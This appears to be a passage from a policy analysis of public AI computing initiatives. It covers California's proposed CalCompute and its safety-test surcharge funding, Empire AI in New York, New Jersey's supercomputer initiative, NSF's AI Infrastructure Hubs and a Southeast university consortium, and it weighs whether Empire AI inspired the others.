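According to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), Rif Saurous of the nonprofit evaluator METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. Public computing would relieve some of that pressure by giving researchers hardware that the companies do not control. But like the Binghamton center, they would still need a developer's cooperation, or a law requiring it, to examine a model with private weights.

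The surcharge might also raise too little. HR&A put the cost of Beta, Empire AI's second machine, at $42 million. At a rate of 10%, developers would have to spend $420 million on verification to cover that amount, and electricity and staff would be extra. Fees are unlikely to reach that level unless the legislature makes testing mandatory, so CalCompute would probably need other money to start. California could choose a smaller machine, or a much larger one like Britain's £225 million Isambard-AI. The framework report is supposed to include a cost estimate.

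Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI praised the agency's paper but noted that it leaves the legislature to decide who pays the verification organizations and who selects them (Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026)). The surcharge works as described only if developers pay. It would also make each test more expensive, which could discourage companies from buying more testing than the law requires. Because the surcharge would fund a general research facility, it might count as a tax under California's constitution, which would require a two-thirds vote in both houses.

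Romo supports the agency's recommendations but calls safety oversight "such a small aspect of what we're talking about". His consortium wants universities, nonprofits and local communities to have more control over how AI develops. CalCompute could deliver less of that control if the state funds it through a charge on safety tests, because the companies paying the charge would have grounds to object if most of the computing time went to other uses.

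Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so the decision will fall to his successor, Xavier Becerra, and the legislature. Becerra supported funding CalCompute during his campaign, Lost Coast Outpost reported. In his response to the agency's paper, he promised quick legislation on safety standards, verification, incident reporting and emergency shutdowns, but did not mention CalCompute.

### The universities' own plans

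California's public universities and colleges are considering their own AI data centers. The community college system has asked the state for $21 million next year to develop a more independent AI network, according to inewsource's *Why CA universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). UC is considering something similar but has made no formal proposal. California State University has had early talks with both systems about working together.

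Administrators mostly want these plans to replace subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT with in-house alternatives, partly to save money and partly to keep data secure. UC's previous contract with OpenAI set a minimum price of $10 per user per month. At that price, $21 million would cover 175,000 people for a year, a small share of the roughly two million community college students. The colleges' claim that their own network would cost a "fraction" of commercial services is therefore plausible, but the saving would depend on how many students used it and how good its models were.

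A system that answers students' questions all day needs different management from a research cluster, where one team may want hundreds of GPUs for a week. But both need buildings, power and skilled staff, and UC is the law's preferred host for CalCompute. If the university systems build first, CalCompute could become an extension of their network. Legislators could also be less willing to fund it if they think the state has already paid for public AI.

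### CalCompute beside Empire AI

Unlike New York, which began with funding, California began with legislation. Governor Hochul announced Empire AI a month before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Empire AI's first machine went into service in October 2024, just after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, and had been running for almost a year when he signed SB 53.

The order of events partly reflects who backed each project. Empire AI had a governor, a wealthy founder and universities that were ready to contribute. CalCompute came from a senator and advocacy groups, who could get it into a bill but had no computing hardware to donate. New York's approach produced results much sooner, but Empire AI's members settled many questions of access among themselves. Under SB 53, unions and public interest groups would help answer those questions before anyone bought hardware.

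CalCompute's supporters also want it to serve a wider range of users than Empire AI, which serves researchers at its member institutions and bars confidential data. The UC CalCompute Coalition's *Public Cloud for Public Good* describes a platform on which state agencies would store records and run AI tools on their own data at a fixed price, while researchers at UC and other California academic institutions would receive free computing time. SB 1047's supporters also wanted to help startups and community groups, and the Government Operations Agency has since added safety testers to the intended users.

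It would be hard to serve all of these users well with one cluster. Agencies need a service that is always available and complies with privacy laws, while researchers can usually wait in a queue. Safety testers may need many GPUs at short notice when a company is about to release a model. Empire AI avoided much of this conflict by choosing a narrow group of users.

The UC CalCompute Coalition calls Empire AI the closest American equivalent to CalCompute, and other supporters have cited Empire AI as a sign of momentum. A January commentary in CalMatters (2025) mentioned New York's $400 million initiative but presented CalCompute as the "vital model" and a template for federal action. Empire AI had a working supercomputer at the time, while CalCompute was a proposal from a vetoed bill.

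## Whether other states followed Empire AI

In October 2026, New Jersey announced a shared AI supercomputer that closely resembles Empire AI, and NSF has started a program to support similar consortia across the country. Governor Hochul's office says Empire AI was the model for the federal program. That is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial, and the evidence that New Jersey followed New York is weaker.

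The widespread praise for Empire AI is weak evidence that it influenced other states. A similar project elsewhere is better evidence, but universities across the country face the same shortage of GPUs, so another state could decide independently to build a shared supercomputer. Showing that Empire AI was the reason requires more, such as a founder saying so or an unusual feature that the newer project copied.

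### Who calls Empire AI a model

Most of the praise comes from people with a stake in the project. In its 2025 paper, the consortium presented Empire AI as "a new model" for academic computing. HR&A Advisors wrote in the study commissioned by Friends of Empire AI that the project makes New York "a national model for how states can lead in AI development". Fred Wilson, whom Tom Secunda had already persuaded to support the idea, predicted in his January 2024 blog post that more states would follow.

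Praise from CalCompute's supporters in California is more independent. Empire AI has joined the group planning CalCompute, so New York's experience may shape the cluster's design. The original proposal came only a month after Hochul's announcement, so New York probably did not inspire it.

### Florida and Massachusetts came first

Florida had a large academic supercomputer before New York did. HR&A describes New York as joining "a growing number of other governments" that invest in such machines, and cites the University of Florida's HiPerGator as an example. In 2020 the university and Nvidia announced a $70 million plan to add an AI supercomputer to HiPerGator. Chris Malachowsky, an Nvidia co-founder and Florida alumnus, gave $25 million. Nvidia contributed another $25 million in hardware, software and services, and the university paid the rest.

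HiPerGator resembles Empire AI in its hardware and its reliance on a wealthy technology founder, but it belongs to one university, whose researchers are its main users. Any influence between the two projects ran from Florida to New York. HR&A cites Florida's plan to hire 100 faculty members in AI and related fields, and quotes its chief information officer on how HiPerGator helps with recruiting. Empire AI's Robert Harrison now makes the same argument for New York.

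Massachusetts has an older consortium. Wilson wrote in his post that the state had "done something similar" on a smaller scale. The Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center opened in Holyoke in 2012. Boston University, Harvard, MIT, Northeastern and the University of Massachusetts built it with help from companies and the state, which paid $25 million, roughly a quarter of the cost. Like Empire AI's future home in Buffalo, it uses hydropower and is in an old industrial city far from the state's main technology cluster. But it is mainly a shared building where each university installs its own computers, while Empire AI's members share the computers.

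Massachusetts has since moved closer to New York's design. In February 2024, five weeks after Hochul announced Empire AI, Governor Maura Healey proposed spending $100 million on an AI hub. That December she announced the Massachusetts AI Hub, which was to add shared AI computing at Holyoke. The state and its partners expected to invest more than $100 million over five years. Healey was building on a partnership more than a decade old, so she could have had the idea without New York's example, though the timing is also consistent with a response to it.

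### New Jersey's supercomputer

New Jersey has the closest match to Empire AI. Governor Mikie Sherrill announced the New Jersey Supercomputer Initiative (NJSCI) on October 20, 2026, with more than $125 million in funding. Newsroom America's *Sherrill Launches $125 Million New Jersey Supercomputer Initiative* (2026), which is based on the governor's release, lists a $75 million personal gift from Malachowsky and his wife, Melody, $25 million from the IT company SHI International, and $25 million from the state. The state's eight research institutions, including Princeton, Rutgers, Kean and Montclair State, also plan to contribute every year.

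| | Empire AI | New Jersey Supercomputer Initiative |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | January 2024 | October 2026 |
| Total funding | More than $500 million | More than $125 million |
| State's share | Up to about two-thirds | About one-fifth |
| Members | Ten universities and research institutions | Eight research institutions and the council of county colleges |
| Site | A state university campus | SHI's existing facilities |
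| Management | A nonprofit formed by the consortium | An independent nonprofit from 2027, with SHI operating the hardware |
| Users | Researchers at member institutions | Researchers, students, entrepreneurs and businesses across the state |

Both projects combine state money, a large private gift and contributions from public and private universities, and a nonprofit runs each. New Jersey expects its machine to double the combined supercomputing capacity of the state's research universities. Beta's estimated cost is $42 million, so $125 million would buy about three such systems, not counting electricity and staff.

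The largest difference is SHI's role. The company already has suitable facilities, so New Jersey does not need to construct a building, and construction is the part of Empire AI that is furthest behind schedule. But the universities will depend on a company to house and operate their machine. They will have much less bargaining power if SHI owns the hardware than if the nonprofit does, because the nonprofit could move its own system to another host when the agreement ends.

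New Jersey's plan to admit businesses is closer to the UK's AI Research Resource than to Empire AI. It addresses the objection that taxpayers are buying a machine most of them cannot use, but professors may have to compete with companies for computing time. The nonprofit will need rules on who gets priority and what companies pay. Dozens of projects are under review for 2027, including work on flood modeling, cancer detection and the safety of large language models.

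The project has drawn opposition over its environmental effects. Tittel (2026), in *The billionaire bargain behind New Jersey's AI push*, called Sherrill's wider plan for supercomputers and data centers "a billionaire's dream and an environmental and ratepayer nightmare". Sherrill's office says NJSCI will bring new clean energy onto the grid. A research cluster in an existing building is a much smaller burden than the commercial data centers in the same complaint, though its electricity use will depend on the machine's size.

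### Where New Jersey's idea came from

The published accounts of New Jersey's project trace it to Nvidia and do not mention New York. Sherrill's predecessor, Phil Murphy, signed an agreement with Nvidia and the state's colleges on January 16, 2026, four days before he left office. The legislature had approved the $25 million for a supercomputer earlier that week. Malachowsky said the agreement came about after Murphy and his team traveled to California over several years to meet him and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, according to *Murphy signs Nvidia AI pact in final major announcement* (Fazelpoor, 2026).

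Malachowsky, who grew up in New Jersey, praised the state for investing in AI before most others did. He singled out its AI Hub, which Murphy and Princeton had announced in December 2023, a few weeks before Hochul announced Empire AI. Malachowsky already had experience with an academic supercomputer as a donor to HiPerGator. His gift to New Jersey is three times what he gave Florida in 2020.

New York may still have influenced New Jersey. Officials in Trenton almost certainly knew about a $400 million project in the state next door, and governors rarely credit a neighbor when they announce their own projects. New Jersey also settled on the same unusual mix of public universities, private universities and a philanthropist. But the features that distinguish its project, a company as host and access for businesses, did not come from Empire AI, and the influence of Florida and Nvidia is better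 documented.

### How the AI Infrastructure Hubs work

The federal program could spread this kind of consortium much further. NSF's *State and Regional Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Hubs* (2026), the call for proposals published on July 31, offers about $100 million for roughly ten awards. Each would provide $4 million to $12 million over five years, and NSF will fund at most one per state or multistate region. The first deadline was November 4, 2026, and NSF plans another every November.

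To win an award, universities must form a consortium, preferably with companies, philanthropies and state or local governments. The consortium pays for all the computing, whether it buys a machine or rents time from a cloud company. NSF pays for three things around the hardware:

- coordination of the consortium
- technical staff, including system administrators, security specialists and "facilitators" who help scientists use AI in their research
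- training for faculty and new course materials for students

Applicants must show that they already have the computing resources or are acquiring them, and that those resources will last the full five years. They can do so with letters of commitment from donors, universities or a state. NSF says state funding is "strongly encouraged" but not required. Applicants must also explain how smaller institutions and community colleges will get access.

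The federal contribution is small beside the cost of a supercomputer. An average award of $10 million is 2% of Empire AI's $500 million, and all ten awards together would equal a fifth. Spread over five years, the average award is $2 million a year, which would pay for a team of ten specialists if each costs $200,000 a year with benefits and overhead. Such a team could be very useful, since many scientists who could benefit from a cluster have never used one, but it cannot help a university that has no cluster.

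The program therefore favors states that have already raised the money. NSF gave applicants about 14 weeks between the call and the first deadline, too little time for most legislatures to approve a new supercomputer. States that need longer can apply for planning grants and try again in 2027. But ten awards averaging $10 million would use up the whole $100 million in one round, so later rounds may depend on new money from Congress.

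New York fits the rules well because Empire AI has working machines, committed funding and a governing board. Its weakness is access, since NSF's reviewers will consider whether a hub's plan reaches many kinds of institutions. SUNY and CUNY include many community colleges, but a New York proposal would be stronger if it also offered computing time to universities outside the consortium.

### Was Empire AI the model for the hubs?

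On August 5, five days after the call for proposals appeared, Governor Hochul's office announced in the headlines of a press release that Empire AI had "served as model" for the program. Hochul was more careful in her quoted statement, saying that the hubs "embrace the same core principle behind Empire AI", namely cooperation among government, universities, philanthropy and industry. That is true, but sharing a principle does not show that the program copied Empire AI.

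In its announcement of the program, NSF instead credits a White House report and an accompanying memorandum on research budgets. Neither the announcement nor the full call for proposals mentions Empire AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, published the report, *Science: A New Golden Age* (2026), on July 21.

The report explains why the administration wanted to give scientists more computing power, but its passages on computing do not explain why NSF chose state consortia. They discuss the billions of dollars that companies spend on AI clusters, partnerships between those companies and federal laboratories, and better access to federal machines. The memorandum tells agencies to create common portals for federal computing and to buy commercial capacity where it is cost-effective. In their passages on computing, neither document proposes that states, universities and donors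 buy supercomputers together.

The closest passage to that idea is about regional economies, where Kratsios argues that states should try different approaches so that "the most successful will discover models others can adapt". His examples are semiconductor projects in Ohio and Texas. NSF published its call only ten days after the report, so its staff had almost certainly been designing the program before the report came out. They probably drew on other sources, and Empire AI is an obvious candidate.

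The best evidence for a direct connection is that NSF lists the Secunda Innovation Fund among the organizations that intend to support participants in the program, alongside Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Dell. The fund bears the name of Empire AI's originator, and it would be natural for Secunda to promote his idea in Washington as he had in New York. Kratsios's case for the hubs also closely resembles Secunda's case for Empire AI. Kratsios said that regional partners could obtain computing at a scale that "no individual stakeholder, and no federal program, could achieve alone".

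Still, a donor can join a program after others have designed it, and the argument for sharing expensive equipment is much older than Empire AI. Massachusetts, for example, had brought together universities, companies and state government by 2012. The hubs also do not require a state contribution or consortium-owned hardware, both defining features of Empire AI, and they put far more emphasis on teaching.

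Empire AI probably influenced the program, either through Secunda or as the best-known working example. The Trump administration has little political reason to credit a Democratic governor, so NSF's silence is weak evidence against the claim. But calling Empire AI the "model" implies that NSF copied New York's design, and the public record does not establish that. A statement from the NSF officials who wrote the program would largely settle the question.

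### The Southeast consortium

The largest consortium announced since then is the Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium, a group of fifteen universities in ten states that the White House announced on October 8, 2026. Its founding members include the University of Texas at Austin, Texas A&M, Vanderbilt and the flagship universities of Alabama, Arkansas, Kentucky and Tennessee (Albertson, 2026, *U of A Joins Consortium to Power Computing and Research in the Southeast*).

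"SI" stands for superintelligence, which usually means AI far more capable than people. Here it reflects a change in official vocabulary. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The consortium's stated purpose, like Empire AI's, is to share powerful computers for scientific research.

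The Southeast consortium's members say they have invested about $1 billion in AI, twice Empire AI's total. But that figure is the sum of what the universities have already spent separately, about $67 million each on average, not a budget for a shared machine. Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt among founding members of Southeast Regional SI Computing Consortium* (2026) describes a "shared regional architecture" through which members will coordinate access to computing, share data and run joint projects. The members have not announced a shared supercomputer or a site for one. So far the plan is closer to a regional version of NAIRR, which pools existing machines, than to Empire AI.

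State governments also have a smaller part in this consortium. Tennessee's economic development department joined the announcement, but universities lead the effort, and no state has announced an appropriation for it comparable to New York's. Neither Arkansas nor Vanderbilt mentions Empire AI in its account of the consortium.

The federal hubs are a more likely influence. The universities announced their consortium less than four weeks before the first deadline, and NSF's rules allow a group of states to apply together. If the consortium won the maximum award of $12 million, each founding member's share would average $160,000 a year, roughly enough for one specialist. Joining a regional bid would also prevent a university from joining one from its own state, because NSF allows each institution to take part in only one proposal.

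New York may also have indirectly influenced the Southeast universities, if Empire AI helped inspire the hubs and the hubs prompted those universities to organize, but both steps are uncertain. Moreover, the University of Texas was running supercomputers for researchers nationwide long before Empire AI existed.

Universities are also finding partners outside the federal program. On November 16, the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois announced in *NCSA Joins the Schmidt Science Computing Network* (2026) that it had joined a network meant to expand advanced computing for science. NSF had not announced any hub awards by early December, and its reviews often take about six months. The first winners will show how many states have raised money for their own computing and how many of those chose to buy a shared machine, as New York did.
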